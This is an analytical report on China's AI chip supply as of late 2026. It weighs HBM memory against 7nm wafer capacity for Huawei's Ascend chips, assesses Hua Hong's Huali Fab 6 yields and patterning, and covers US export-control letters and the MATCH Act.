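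A new US rule has increased the competition for such wafers. 郑 (2026) reports in *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* that since 19 November foreign foundries can no longer clear mainland Chinese designers' chips of 16nm and below just by checking that the chips have fewer than 30 billion transistors. Designers of new phone, car and optical-communication chips must wait for a licence or an official classification, or find a mainland foundry. TSMC has reportedly suspended the affected orders, but this is unconfirmed and the company did not answer the newspaper's questions.

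If many of the Chinese phone makers that buy from TSMC have to switch to Chinese foundries, demand for 7nm wafers there will rise without any increase in demand for HBM. Shares in Biren fell by almost a quarter on 25 November, even though it had lost access to TSMC years earlier. Investors may have expected it to wait longer for production capacity in China, though one day's trading is weak evidence of their reasons.

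### Whether the new roadmap changes the estimates

Epoch AI made its estimates before Huawei announced on 17 September 2026 that the 960DT would arrive three quarters ahead of schedule. The new date hardly affects the 2026 figures, since the chip goes on sale in 2027. At most, Huawei might set aside some HBM late in 2026 for the first batch.

The 960DT could make memory much scarcer in 2027. Epoch AI assumed that each 950DT made in 2026 has 96 GB. The 960DT has three times as much memory but only twice the computing speed. Enough HBM for 240,000 of the 950DTs would supply only 80,000 of the 960DTs, which would have a third less computing power in total. If each 960DT contained twice as much compute silicon as a 950DT, Huawei would also need a third less compute silicon.

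Memory speed is another difficulty. A stack of HBM3E can supply about 1.2 TB/s, and a stack of HBM3 about 0.8 TB/s. If the 960DT has eight stacks, it can reach 9.6 TB/s only with memory that performs like true HBM3E, which CXMT's memory reportedly doesn't yet do.

Huawei would be unlikely to bring forward the chip that needs the most memory if it expected to have none for it. It may have a better supply than Epoch AI assumes, or it may plan a small first batch. The September announcement doesn't give chip volumes, so it doesn't show which is true. 董 (2026) reports in *华为全联接大会* that Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 Ascend 950 "supernodes", systems that link many chips, but their sizes vary. In July Huawei showed one with 1,024 chips. If all of them were that large, they would contain over a million chips, nearly Epoch AI's total for both versions of the 950 for the year, so most must be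 much smaller.

The new roadmap also splits the 960, a single chip in the 2025 plan, into DT and PR versions. Epoch AI had seen no sign that Huawei would use non-HBM memory after the 950. If the 960PR uses cheaper memory, as the 950PR does, Huawei will be able to turn extra wafers into AI chips in 2027 too.

### When memory stops being the main limit

Epoch AI expects the HBM shortage to ease. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Huawei could then make the equivalent of about a million H100s a year with Chinese HBM alone. That is roughly eight times what Chinese HBM allows in 2026, but still about 1% of Nvidia's output.

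Huawei would then need many more wafers. A million H100s would be equivalent to about a million Ascend 960s, which would take roughly 6,000 to 9,000 wafers a month on the earlier assumptions about silicon and yield. The 950DTs that use Chinese HBM in 2026 take about 1,000. The increase would be about as large as Hua Hong's entire planned initial capacity, or larger. SMIC could absorb it easily if SemiAnalysis's estimates of its capacity are right, but with difficulty if Nikkei's are. Wafers could become the limit sooner if Huawei put less HBM in each chip to make its supply go further.

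### Whether memory or wafers are scarcer

Most analysts who emphasise wafer supply haven't compared it with memory supply. Liang and Li compared it with design skill, and the TMTPost column ranks access to production lines above technology. Both views could be right even if HBM were scarcer than wafers.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, points out that Huawei's new chip for 2026, the 950, is less powerful than its best chip of 2025. It suggests that SMIC and other Chinese fabs may be struggling to make high-performing AI chips at scale. Huawei would have had less reason to shrink its dies if it had plenty of good wafers. But it must have chosen the 950's design well before production began, so the choice is better evidence of what Huawei expected from SMIC than of how many wafers SMIC could spare in 2026.

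The argument that memory is the bottleneck also rests on fewer independent sources than it appears to. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC would no longer be the bottleneck, and Epoch AI took its figures for CXMT's expansion from SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI assumes that HBM remains the limit through 2028 and does not model SMIC's output. It says its figures for domestic production would be upper bounds if compute dies or packaging ran short first.

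The best independent evidence comes from buyers. Reuters' sources said that Chinese AI chip companies had struggled to get enough advanced memory to raise output, and that CXMT was going ahead for this reason despite its poor yields. Companies would be unlikely to pay several times the world price for HBM unless they had compute dies to use with it. In 2026, memory is probably the tighter limit on Huawei's most valuable chips, while either wafers or demand could be limiting the 950PR.

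If memory is the limit, Huawei's stock of finished compute dies should be growing. Publishing that figure would settle the question, but Huawei has no reason to do so. Shipments in 2027 will provide another test, as CXMT's HBM output rises. If Huawei then sells more DT chips without selling fewer PR chips or getting more wafers from SMIC, it must have had dies it couldn't use for lack of memory. If PR sales fall by about as much as DT sales rise, Huawei is moving a fixed supply of dies from one chip to the other, and a second foundry would increase its output.

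## Whether Huali can make 7nm chips in useful numbers

A few thousand wafers a month could supply Huawei with tens of thousands of AI chips or almost none, depending on how many of the dies work. Huali lists no process between 22nm and 7nm, so its past production is of little use in judging its chances. SMIC's record is a better guide, because SMIC took the same route a few years earlier with similar machines.

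### From flat transistors to fins

A transistor is a switch whose gate turns on and off the current through a strip of silicon called the channel. In a typical 28nm chip, the channel lies flat and the gate sits on top of it. When designers make such a transistor much shorter, the gate loses control of the silicon below the surface, and current leaks through even when the switch is off. To reduce this leakage, most foundries have used channels shaped like thin, upright fins since about the 14nm generation, with the gate wrapped over the top and both sides.

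To make fins, a fab etches trenches into the silicon, leaving rows of narrow walls. It fills the trenches with insulator, then etches some of it away so the tops of the walls stick out. Next it lays the gates across the walls and grows new crystal on either side of each gate, where the wiring will make contact. Fab 6 already has machines for etching silicon and depositing films, but its engineers would need new recipes for nearly all of these steps, and probably some new machines.

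SMIC's chips give an idea of the precision required. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis's teardown laboratory cut through the Kirin 9030, Huawei's phone processor made on SMIC's N+3 process, and found transistor fins about 9.5 times as tall as they are wide, compared with 7.8 times on N6, a TSMC process of similar density. Taller fins carry more current and narrower ones give the gate more control, but fins that are too tall and narrow become fragile and uneven, which lowers yield.

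### Printing finer lines than the machine can print

The fins on N+3 are about 32nm apart, measured from the centre of one to the centre of the next. A DUV immersion machine can't print lines that close together in one exposure. The smallest spacing it can print is

spacing = 2 × k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, 193nm. NA is the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens focuses on the wafer, and is 1.35 on these machines. k₁ depends on how well the fab controls the process. It can't go below 0.25, and a practical value is about 0.28, which gives a spacing of 80nm. Several of the Kirin 9030's middle wiring layers have spacings of 80 to 82nm, so SMIC can probably print them in one exposure.

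For finer layers, SMIC appears to use self-aligned double patterning, which halves the spacing:

1. The lithography machine prints parallel lines 80nm apart, and the fab etches them into a temporary material.
2. The fab coats the lines with a thin film, which covers their tops, their sides and the gaps between them.
3. It etches straight down, removing the film from the tops and gaps but leaving it on the sides.
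4. It removes the original lines. Two thin walls remain for each one, so the walls are 40nm apart.
5. It uses the walls as a stencil to etch the layer below.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning repeats steps 2 to 4, using the first set of walls as the starting lines. STEEL Team and colleagues conclude that SMIC prints its N+3 fins 128nm apart, then halves the spacing to 64nm and again to 32nm. The finest wires, 32.5nm apart, also seem to need quadruple patterning. Double patterning is enough for the next two layers, at 38 and 40nm.

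The method is called self-aligned because the thickness of the film sets the spacing, so the fab doesn't have to align a second set of printed lines with the first. But any unevenness in the film changes the line width. The finest wires in the Kirin 9030 alternate between about 21.5 and 24nm in width, which the teardown team interprets as a sign of quadruple patterning.

Alignment still matters, because the method can produce only long parallel lines. A circuit needs breaks in those lines, so the fab has to use more masks to cut them. Each cut must break one line without touching its neighbours. When lines are 32nm apart, the edges of a cut can be off by only about 8nm, including errors in both its size and its position.

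Each extra mask also adds production time. Fabs often allow a day or more per mask, including the related coating, etching, cleaning and measuring, so 20 extra masks would keep a wafer in the fab about three weeks longer. While a process is new, engineers would have to wait that much longer to find out whether a correction worked.

Defects also add up across layers. Suppose a process has 60 patterned layers and each adds 0.005 fatal defects per square centimetre, for a total of 0.3. About 30% of dies the size of those in Huawei's Ascend 950 would work. Adding 20 equally clean layers would raise the total to 0.4 and reduce the share of working dies to 20%.

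A fab can still make 7nm chips without EUV machines. Dick James notes in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*, an article for TechInsights, that TSMC and Intel both made 7nm products with DUV immersion machines, though production takes longer and yields are probably lower. TSMC sold such chips in large numbers, so the printing method alone can't explain poor yields at SMIC. Experience and the quality of the other machines on the line also matter. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, writes that China has not shown that it has caught up in high-end metrology, the equipment a fab needs to measure patterns and their alignment so that it can correct errors.

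### Whether Fab 6 has suitable lithography machines

Huali probably had suitable machines before the 7nm work began. In October 2018 Yicai Global reported that Huali had started up a 38.7 billion yuan, 300 mm plant intended for 28nm to 14nm processes. The date and processes fit Fab 6. A plant intended for 14nm needs immersion machines, and ASML was already selling the NXT:1980, which Patel and colleagues consider capable of 7nm-class logic. They wrote in 2025 that China could still import it, and that even some of SMIC's plants were allowed to have it.

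A small line wouldn't need many of these machines. Suppose, for illustration, that a 7nm wafer needs 60 immersion exposures and that one machine completes 100,000 exposures a month, or about 140 an hour. Two machines would be enough for 3,000 wafers a month. If a 28nm wafer needs 15 such exposures, Huali would give up four 28nm wafers for each 7nm wafer. That would be 12,000 a month, or 30% of the 40,000 planned for the plant.

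Expansion would be much harder. On the same assumptions, 20,000 7nm wafers a month would take 12 machines, twice as many as the plant would need to run entirely on 28nm. Huali could start with machines it already owned, but would have to buy more to become a large 7nm manufacturer. It would also need other equipment. In April 2026, Washington stopped American companies from shipping some of this equipment to Fab 6 without a licence.

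### How SMIC reached 7nm

SMIC had mass-produced chips with fin-shaped transistors (FinFETs) before it tried 7nm. Its 14nm process, the first in China to use them, entered volume production in 2019, according to AnandTech's *SMIC Begins Volume Production of 14 nm FinFET Chips*. Gizmochina's *SMIC says it has improved the yield rate* (2020) reports that SMIC was still improving the yield in August 2020, after it had already supplied Huawei with a phone processor, the Kirin 710A. Huawei has therefore accepted chips from an unfinished Chinese process before.

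SMIC's first 7nm-class process, N+1, came next. Wccftech's *Chinese SMIC Finishes Tape Out Of Its First Stage 7nm Equivalent Node* reported a tape-out by the chip designer Innosilicon in the months after the US tightened its rules on Huawei in 2020. By 2022 SMIC was shipping N+1 chips, and TechInsights had found 7nm features in a Bitcoin-mining processor from MinerVa. The last SMIC process TechInsights had seen was 14nm, and Abt, in *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, calls the step a big jump. But a mining chip is an easy first product. It is small and consists mostly of copies of one simple circuit, so it can tolerate faults that would ruin a phone processor.

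Huawei's Kirin 9000S of 2023, made on N+2, was a harder test. TechInsights measured its die at 107 mm², 2% larger than that of the Kirin 9000, which TSMC made for Huawei. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* repeats a claim that N+2 is a close copy of TSMC's N7. The later Kirin 9030 was made on N+3, which TechInsights considered the most advanced chip manufacturing process in China at the time, according to Bloomberg's *China's Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025). N+3 has a slightly higher transistor density than TSMC's N6, which uses EUV.

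The new chips are less impressive on power efficiency. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports a significant efficiency gap with foreign rivals. In the SemiAnalysis comparison, one of Apple's low-power cores was 20% faster than Huawei's fastest core and used 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's. Some of that gap comes from Apple's better designs and newer TSMC processes. Two of the Kirin's three types of core failed to hold their rated top speeds. Huali's chips could have the same problems, since a die can be free of defects and still be too slow or too hot to sell.

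SMIC has nevertheless shown that a Chinese foundry can make small 7nm chips in very large numbers. In October 2026 Huawei announced that it had shipped over 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. If nearly all of these products contained a 7nm die of about 137 mm², and 70% of the dies worked, SMIC must have processed an average of more than 8,000 wafers a month to make them.

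### SMIC's yields on AI chips

AI dies are several times larger, and there is less evidence about them. The best-known figures come from an early 2025 Financial Times article, relayed by TechPowerUp. The newspaper reported that yields on Huawei's Ascend chips had risen from 20% to 40% within a year, making the production line profitable for the first time. Two insiders said that Huawei and SMIC were aiming for 60%.

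For a 665 mm² die, the size used in the Ascend 910C, those yields correspond to about 0.24, 0.14 and 0.08 defects per square centimetre. The 40% figure may overstate the yield of SMIC's process. Many 910C dies came from TSMC, and it is unclear from the report whether the figure excludes them. It may also include dies on which Huawei has switched off a few faulty parts.

Epoch AI's example is more pessimistic. If 70% of SMIC's Kirin dies work, the process has about 0.26 defects per square centimetre, and only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. At that defect density, about 18% of 910C dies and 35% of Ascend 950 dies would work. The 70% is an assumption, so this doesn't disprove the Financial Times figures, but both figures can be right only if Kirin yields are well above 70% or the Ascend figure includes imperfect dies.

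Other analysts give no numbers but agree that yields are low. Patel and colleagues called SMIC's 7nm yields poor in September 2025, citing the immature process, export controls and the difficulty of making large dies. The analysts cited in the March 2026 Reuters story called these yields weak. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicts that N+3 will not be viable for data-centre AI chips because too few of the large dies will work.

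Huawei seems to have gone ahead anyway. Epoch AI reports that SMIC makes the Ascend 950 on N+3 and that one version was in volume production in early 2026. TechInsights may still be right about the economics, since Huawei can accept costs that would put off a customer with access to TSMC. A reasonable guess for SMIC is about 0.14 to 0.26 defects per square centimetre. Huali's line is newer and would probably start with more.

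### What Huali has done before

Huali has promised advanced chips before. Shine's *New wafer plant to tap demand*, written before Huali's new plant opened in 2018, reported that the plant would have 28-to-14nm technology, which Huali called the most advanced on the Chinese mainland. Production was to start at 10,000 wafers a month and reach about 40,000 by 2022.

By October 2020 the group had an 8-megabit SRAM at 14nm, according to a conference speech by Zhou Weiping, an executive vice-president at a Hua Hong company, reported in China Electronics News (2020). Foundries use SRAM, a kind of memory, to test new processes because it packs transistors tightly and engineers can locate each faulty cell. A working SRAM shows that the basic transistors and fine wiring function, but not that the foundry can make a customer's whole chip at a profit.

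Nearly six years later, the website for Fab 6 still listed only 28 and 22nm. Huali therefore seems to have got 14nm working in tests but not to have put it into commercial production, perhaps for lack of customers or equipment. Its engineers probably had some relevant experience when they started on 7nm, since making the SRAM would have given them some practice with fins. But the company has little or no experience of the next stage, raising the yield while making thousands of wafers for customers.

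### A possible licence from SMIC

Huali may not have had to develop its own 7nm process. STEEL Team and colleagues write that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Huali at the government's direction, not by choice, but they don't name a source for this.

The timetable makes the claim more believable. Huali's research reportedly began in 2025, and a customer was using the line for a tape-out by March 2026. SMIC, which was already selling FinFET chips, needed roughly a year to get from volume production at 14nm to its first N+1 tape-out. Huali could hardly have moved that fast from 22nm without a process to copy.

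A licence would give Huali the sequence of steps and the design rules, but not SMIC's yields. Engineers tune each step to the machines in their own fab, and Huali would have to repeat that work, especially if it used different equipment.

Which AI chips Huali could make, and how easily, depends on the process it installs. A newcomer would find N+2 easier than N+3. Its finest wires are about 40nm apart, so double patterning is enough to make them. But the Ascend 950 uses N+3. The older 910C was designed for N+2, according to earlier reports relayed by TrendForce, so it would suit an N+2 line. Reuters' sources said only that Huali was preparing a 7nm process.

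### What 3,000 wafers a month would give Huawei

Two formulas turn wafers into an estimate of working chips. The number of dies of area *A* (in mm²) that fit on a 300 mm wafer is about

π × 150² / A − π × 300 / √(2A)

The first formula divides the area of the wafer by the area of the die, then subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. It gives about 143 dies per wafer for the Ascend 950's 400 mm² dies and about 80 for the 910C's 665 mm² dies. The second formula is the earlier one for yield, e^(−*AD*), with *A* now in cm² and *D* in defects per cm².

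At 0.3 defects per cm², about 43 of the 143 Ascend 950 dies on a wafer work. Each chip needs two working dies, so a wafer gives about 21 chips. The table shows the results for other defect rates and for the 910C.

| Defects per cm² | Working 950 dies per wafer | Ascend 950s a month | Working 910C dies per wafer | Ascend 910Cs a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 82 | 123,000 | 32 | 48,000 |
| 0.3 | 43 | 65,000 | 11 | 16,000 |
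| 0.5 | 19 | 29,000 | 3 | 4,300 |
| 1.0 | 3 | 4,000 | 0.1 | 160 |

These defect rates are illustrative, since nobody has published one for Fab 6. The first row corresponds to the 40% yield that the Financial Times reported for SMIC. The table leaves out packaging losses, which would lower the totals, and the sale of partly working dies, which would raise them.

At 0.3 defects per cm², a line running at full capacity for a year would make dies for about 780,000 Ascend 950s, nearly three quarters of the number that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. At 0.5, it would make enough for 350,000, still a useful addition if Huawei had enough memory for them. At 1.0, the total would fall below 50,000, and the line would be useful mainly for practice. The planned output of about 3,000 wafers a month could therefore matter a great deal to Huawei, but only if Huali's yields get fairly close to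 SMIC's.

The 910C is a poor choice for an immature line because its dies are larger than the 950's. When defects rise from 0.3 to 0.5 per cm², output of the 910C falls by almost three quarters, and output of the 950 falls by just over half. If Huali has only N+2, Huawei would have to redraw the 950 before Huali could make it. SMIC's logic and memory cells both take up about 22% more area on N+2, so the redrawn die would measure nearly 490 mm². At 0.3 defects per cm², 3,000 wafers a month would then yield about 39,000 chips instead of 65,000, although N+2 is an easier process and might also have fewer defects.

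Phone processors would suit a new line much better than AI chips. Even at one defect per cm², about a quarter of 137 mm² dies would work, so 3,000 wafers a month would yield processors for some 350,000 phones. Huawei might therefore get more from Huali by moving its Kirin phone chips there first and using the freed capacity at SMIC for its Ascend AI chips. The April Reuters story reported a plan to move AI chips instead. Huawei may have expected good yields at Huali, or Reuters' sources may have been describing a later stage.

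The yield formula assumes that defects fall evenly and at random. Real defects tend to cluster, so several hit the same die and fewer dies are lost. A common formula that allows for moderate clustering, (1 + *AD*/2)^(−2), raises the estimated yield for the 950 at 0.5 defects per cm² from 14% to 25%, or about 54,000 chips a month. Neither formula allows for faults that aren't random, such as a badly misaligned layer, which can ruin every die on a wafer. Such faults usually cause much of the loss in a new process's first months.

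### From a tape-out to volume production

A foundry can make its first working chip long before it can sell chips in quantity. In test production, engineers run small batches, often of SRAM and other test circuits, to see whether the process works. A tape-out adds a customer's design. The wafers may carry designs from several customers, who share the cost of the masks. Each customer may receive only a few dozen prototypes. If some work, the designers know that their circuit is sound, but neither they nor the foundry knows yet what share of dies will work from month to month.

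Many foundries then offer risk production, in which the customer orders saleable wafers before the foundry has finished proving the process and accepts the loss if too many dies fail. Volume production begins when the yield is steady enough for both sides to plan around it. The foundry then has to keep all its machines matched, so that a wafer gives the same result whichever machines it passes through.

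Huali was near the beginning of this sequence in March 2026. Reuters described the line under the heading "Test production underway", and the only chip work it mentioned was Biren's tape-out. If Huali's masks were ready soon afterwards, Biren could have had its first prototypes by the summer. Reliability tests take about six weeks. If the design then needed one correction, a second set of prototypes would have followed around the end of the year. Production of wafers for sale could start after that, and finished AI chips would reach customers in mid-2027 at the earliest. If the first design worked without changes, this would take about four months less.

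SMIC's history suggests a slower pace. SMIC took up to two years after Innosilicon's tape-out to get N+1 chips into a product on sale, and about three years to make a 7nm phone processor in volume. At that rate, Huali's first commercial chips would come by early 2028 and a demanding processor in 2029. Huali, however, is following a proven route, with Huawei's help if Reuters' sources are right and possibly with SMIC's recipes, so some commercial output in the second half of 2027 is plausible. A large supply of Ascend dies before then would be surprising, because no report has mentioned a tape-out by Huawei itself.

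Huali could still meet its target of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. That target was for capacity, so the company would only need to have the machines installed and ready. A new line rarely runs full at first, and engineers use many of its wafers for experiments.

### Evidence from Fab 6 up to December 2026

By early December 2026 nobody had publicly reported an output figure, a yield or a finished chip from the 7nm line at Fab 6. Coverage of the US letters in April, which TrendForce relayed, repeated the year-end target but reported no progress towards it.

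News since then from Hua Hong's listed company (华虹公司) doesn't show whether Huali can make 7nm chips in useful numbers, because Fab 6 belongs to another part of the group. The listed company's second-quarter results, published in August, show record sales of $717.5 million from specialised older processes. It had no reason to mention 7nm in them, whether or not the line was running.

Silence from the companies is normal in this business. TechInsights had to take apart a Bitcoin miner to find SMIC's first 7nm features, and a phone to confirm that SMIC had made the Kirin 9000S. Chips from Huali may be discovered the same way, perhaps in a Biren card, but they could be harder to identify. TechInsights recognised SMIC's work partly from distinctive features on the die, and if Huali uses SMIC's process, its chips may look much like SMIC's.

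Revenue could give an earlier sign. TrendForce estimated the whole group's second-quarter revenue at $1.27 billion. Subtracting the listed company's sales leaves about $550 million, most of which presumably came from Fab 5 and Fab 6. If Huali sold 9,000 wafers of 7nm chips a quarter at, say, $10,000 each, that would add $90 million, or about 16%, to the $550 million. An increase of that size would be easy to see in 2027, though higher prices for 28nm chips could also cause one.

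## Whether US export controls can stop the Hua Hong line

Huali depends on foreign machines for its 7nm line, and in April 2026 the US government tried to block some of them. Freifeld reported on 28 April that the Commerce Department had written to at least a handful of suppliers the week before, ordering them to halt certain shipments to two Hua Hong plants. She cited two people familiar with the matter, and the department declined to comment.

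Her sources believed that the recipients included Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA, the three largest American makers of chip equipment. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, states this as fact in *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026), but it relies on the same Reuters story, so it doesn't confirm the names.

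The two plants are Fab 6, where Reuters' sources place the 7nm work, and Fab 8A, which they believed was still under construction. US officials thought both might make China's most sophisticated chips. The letters covered tools and "other materials", and also aimed to prevent shipments to Huali. By naming plants, the department did not have to decide which of Huali's companies owned the machines. The inclusion of Fab 8A suggests that officials expected Hua Hong to make advanced chips at a second site, or wanted to stop it from receiving machines there for use at Fab 6.

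### How an is-informed letter works

An is-informed letter tells a company that it needs a licence to ship particular goods to a particular customer or place. Since 2022, US rules have required a licence for equipment that the seller knows will go to a Chinese plant making logic chips at 16 or 14nm or below. Fab 6 officially makes 28 and 22nm chips, so a supplier could have said it knew of nothing more advanced there. A supplier that has received a letter can no longer say this. The letter also takes effect at once, while a new regulation can take months to write.

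Reuters described the letters as an order to halt shipments, and FDD called them a ban. All About Industries' *USA Stops Delivery of Chip Manufacturing Equipment to Hua Hong* says more precisely that certain deliveries now need a licence. The possibility of a licence may not help Hua Hong much. China Daily's *Restrictive policy destabilizes industry and supply chains* (2026), an opinion article in a state newspaper, reports that the South Korean company SK Hynix had been seeking licences to expand a memory plant in the Chinese city of Dalian. The company argued that the plant's revenue would help pay for a $45 billion investment in New York. Nearly ten meetings with commerce officials since late August had not produced an agreement by November. Hua Hong has a much weaker case for a licence, as a Chinese state-owned foundry that wants to make 7nm AI chips.

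A letter binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor without one may still be able to ship. In 2022 the department sent letters to Nvidia and AMD about AI chips, and to Lam, Applied Materials and KLA about advanced Chinese fabs. It then put the restrictions into rules covering more companies. According to Freifeld, the Trump administration has used such letters fairly often but has not always turned them into regulations.

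The department does not appear to have turned the Hua Hong letters into a rule by early December 2026, although it was writing other chip rules at the time. One of these restricts Chinese companies' remote access to American AI chips but does not cover chipmaking equipment. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) welcomed that rule on 16 November.

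### What the American machines do

TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China No.2 Foundry* (2026) lists the three companies' main products as etching, deposition and process-control machines. Each has competitors, but their machines are not as good.

| American company | What its machines do | Other foreign makers | Chinese makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lam Research | Etch patterns and deposit films | Tokyo Electron (Japan) | AMEC, Naura |
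| Applied Materials | Deposit films, grow crystal, implant atoms, polish wafers | Tokyo Electron, ASM International (Netherlands), Jusung Engineering (South Korea) | Naura, Hwatsing |
| KLA | Find defects, measure line widths and alignment | Hitachi High-Tech (Japan), ASML (Netherlands), Nova (Israel) | Skyverse, SiCarrier |

Etching and deposition matter more at 7nm than at 28nm because multiple patterning relies on them. If a deposited film is one nanometre too thick on part of the wafer, a line meant to be 16nm wide will be about 6% too wide there. The etching machine then has to cut straight down through one material and stop at the next.

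KLA's machines help engineers find faults in the machines that make the chips. Suppose an etching machine on a line running 3,000 wafers a month starts to damage every wafer. If the fab inspects wafers daily, it loses about 100 before it finds the fault. If it finds the fault only in finished chips three months later, up to 9,000 wafers will have gone through the machine.

Of the three companies' products, KLA's machines are probably the hardest to replace with Chinese ones. Chinese companies already sell many etching and deposition machines, but Hsiao saw no evidence that they had caught up in high-end metrology. Hua Hong Group's October 2026 agreements with four Chinese toolmakers do little to fill this gap, because none of the four specialises in inspection.

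A fab can run with too few or older inspection machines, but its engineers will find faults more slowly and its yields will take longer to rise. On the earlier estimates, a fab stuck at 0.5 defects per square centimetre instead of 0.3 would lose more than half its output of Ascend 950 dies. The letters could therefore greatly reduce Huawei's supply from Hua Hong without stopping the line.

### New machines, parts and service

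A foundry buys most of its equipment when it builds a plant or converts an old one to a new process, and Hua Hong was reportedly doing both. One of Freifeld's sources said American suppliers could lose billions of dollars in sales, especially if they were supplying a plant that was being built or converted.

That figure is hard to explain with the initial 7nm line alone. Suppose the equipment for each 1,000 wafers a month costs $250 million and American companies supply 40% of it. They would earn $300 million from a new 3,000-wafer line, and would lose $2 billion only if Hua Hong had planned capacity for about 20,000 wafers a month. The source may have known of a large plan for Fab 8A, or may have counted several years of sales. Such an expansion is at least affordable, since the roughly $4 billion that shareholders put into Huali in 2025 would buy equipment for about 16,000 wafers a month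 on the same assumption.

The toolmakers' share prices are no guide to the losses. Applied Materials closed 5.8% lower on the day of the report, KLA 4.7% and Lam 3.1%. But investingLive's *The OpenAI report today hit chipmakers hard and now there is this* (2026) noted that the shares were already down 5 to 6% when news of the letters appeared, so Lam and KLA ended the day no lower than they were before the news.

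Machines that Hua Hong already owns also need American parts and servicing. The plasma in an etching machine slowly eats away parts of the chamber, so the fab has to replace them regularly. The toolmaker's engineers often do the more difficult repairs and adjustments. Chinese workshops can copy many simple parts, but the lasers, lenses and software in an inspection machine are much harder. Freifeld's sources did not say whether the letters cover servicing, so the letters' effect on existing machines is uncertain.

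The timing suggests that the letters will hurt expansion more than the first chips. If Biren was already using the line for a tape-out in March, Huali must have had at least one working machine for nearly every step. To reach a few thousand wafers a month by December, it would need several of each of the slower machines. Toolmakers usually take months to build and install them, so Huali would have had to order most of them before the letters went out. Any that had not yet left the United States could be stuck there.

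### Ways round the letters

The United States put SMIC on its Entity List in December 2020, a few months after Innosilicon's tape-out on N+1, but SMIC was shipping N+1 chips by 2022. Huali had reached about the same stage when the letters arrived. The 2020 listing applied its strictest treatment only to equipment needed specifically for chips of 10nm and below, so SMIC could keep buying many machines that worked for both old and new processes. Its record is good evidence that a foundry with a basic set of machines can carry on under restrictions, but weaker evidence that Huali can expand under tighter ones.

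Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, told Reuters that the letters were "an overdue and welcome first step". But he said they would have an effect only if they covered all shipments from American toolmakers, including those from overseas subsidiaries. Lam builds machines in Malaysia, and Applied Materials and KLA build them in Singapore. US export controls apply to some foreign-made machines, depending on their type and on the American parts and technology in them. The letters could require licences for these shipments too, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the text.

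Even if the letters meet McGuire's condition, they do not bind Japanese, Dutch or South Korean companies. Reuters noted that Hua Hong might be able to replace the American tools with foreign or Chinese ones. Even FDD, which wants stricter controls, concedes that Washington "cannot fully prevent" Beijing from building up its foundries, because ASML and Tokyo Electron have serviced machines in China and sold key inputs to Chinese companies. FDD does not report that either company has taken over orders for Fab 6.

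Changing suppliers would slow Huali down. A recipe for a Lam etching machine won't work unchanged on one from Tokyo Electron or AMEC, so engineers have to adjust the recipe and process test wafers until the results match.

Hua Hong might also have American machines elsewhere. Its listed company is equipping a large plant in Wuxi for older chips, and the reported letters name only Fab 6 and Fab 8A. If the group moved machines from Wuxi to Fab 6 without a licence, it would break US rules, and American suppliers would probably stop selling to Wuxi. That would hurt Hua Hong badly, since most of its business is in older chips. Nobody has reported such a transfer.

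None of these substitutes solves Hua Hong's lithography problem. Huali probably has enough immersion machines for an initial line but not for a much larger one, and Chinese makers produce very few of them. The letters don't apply to ASML, so Dutch export policy could limit Huali's expansion more than the letters do.

### The bill aimed at ASML and Tokyo Electron

In April 2026, US lawmakers introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would try to control this foreign supply. It would name Hua Hong, SMIC and Huawei as restricted companies, according to investingLive as relayed by TrendForce. A draft dated 27 March, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), calls for allied governments to restrict some kinds of equipment throughout China. For certain Chinese plants, it also calls for them to require licences for all relevant exports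 and servicing, and normally to refuse those licences.

Lawmakers soon narrowed the bill. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Considers Softening Proposed China Chip Tool Bill* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the revised text still restricted ASML's immersion machines throughout China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* (2026). The Commerce Department sent its letters the same week, though no source links the two.

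The bill gives allies 150 days to match American controls. If they don't, the Commerce Department must impose its own controls on their companies' equipment through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export law to goods made abroad with American technology. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML's lithography machines and Tokyo Electron's etching machines all depend on some American technology. If the companies broke the rule, Washington could fine them, seize assets or cut them off from that technology. In April, FDD also suggested that Washington raise the possibility of using this rule in negotiations with Tokyo and Amsterdam.

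In July Senate leaders put the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips into a package of amendments to the annual defence bill, according to a Washington newsletter that Senator Banks's office (2026) reposted. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures on 3 December, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported. Scott's approval was the last the three bills needed to join the package, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Negotiators had also softened the servicing rules, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban.

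The bill was not yet law when Faisal wrote on 4 December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. If the president signed this one at the end of December and the 150 days began then, they would end in late May 2027. Huali could meanwhile take delivery of foreign machines it had already ordered, where Dutch and Japanese rules allowed.

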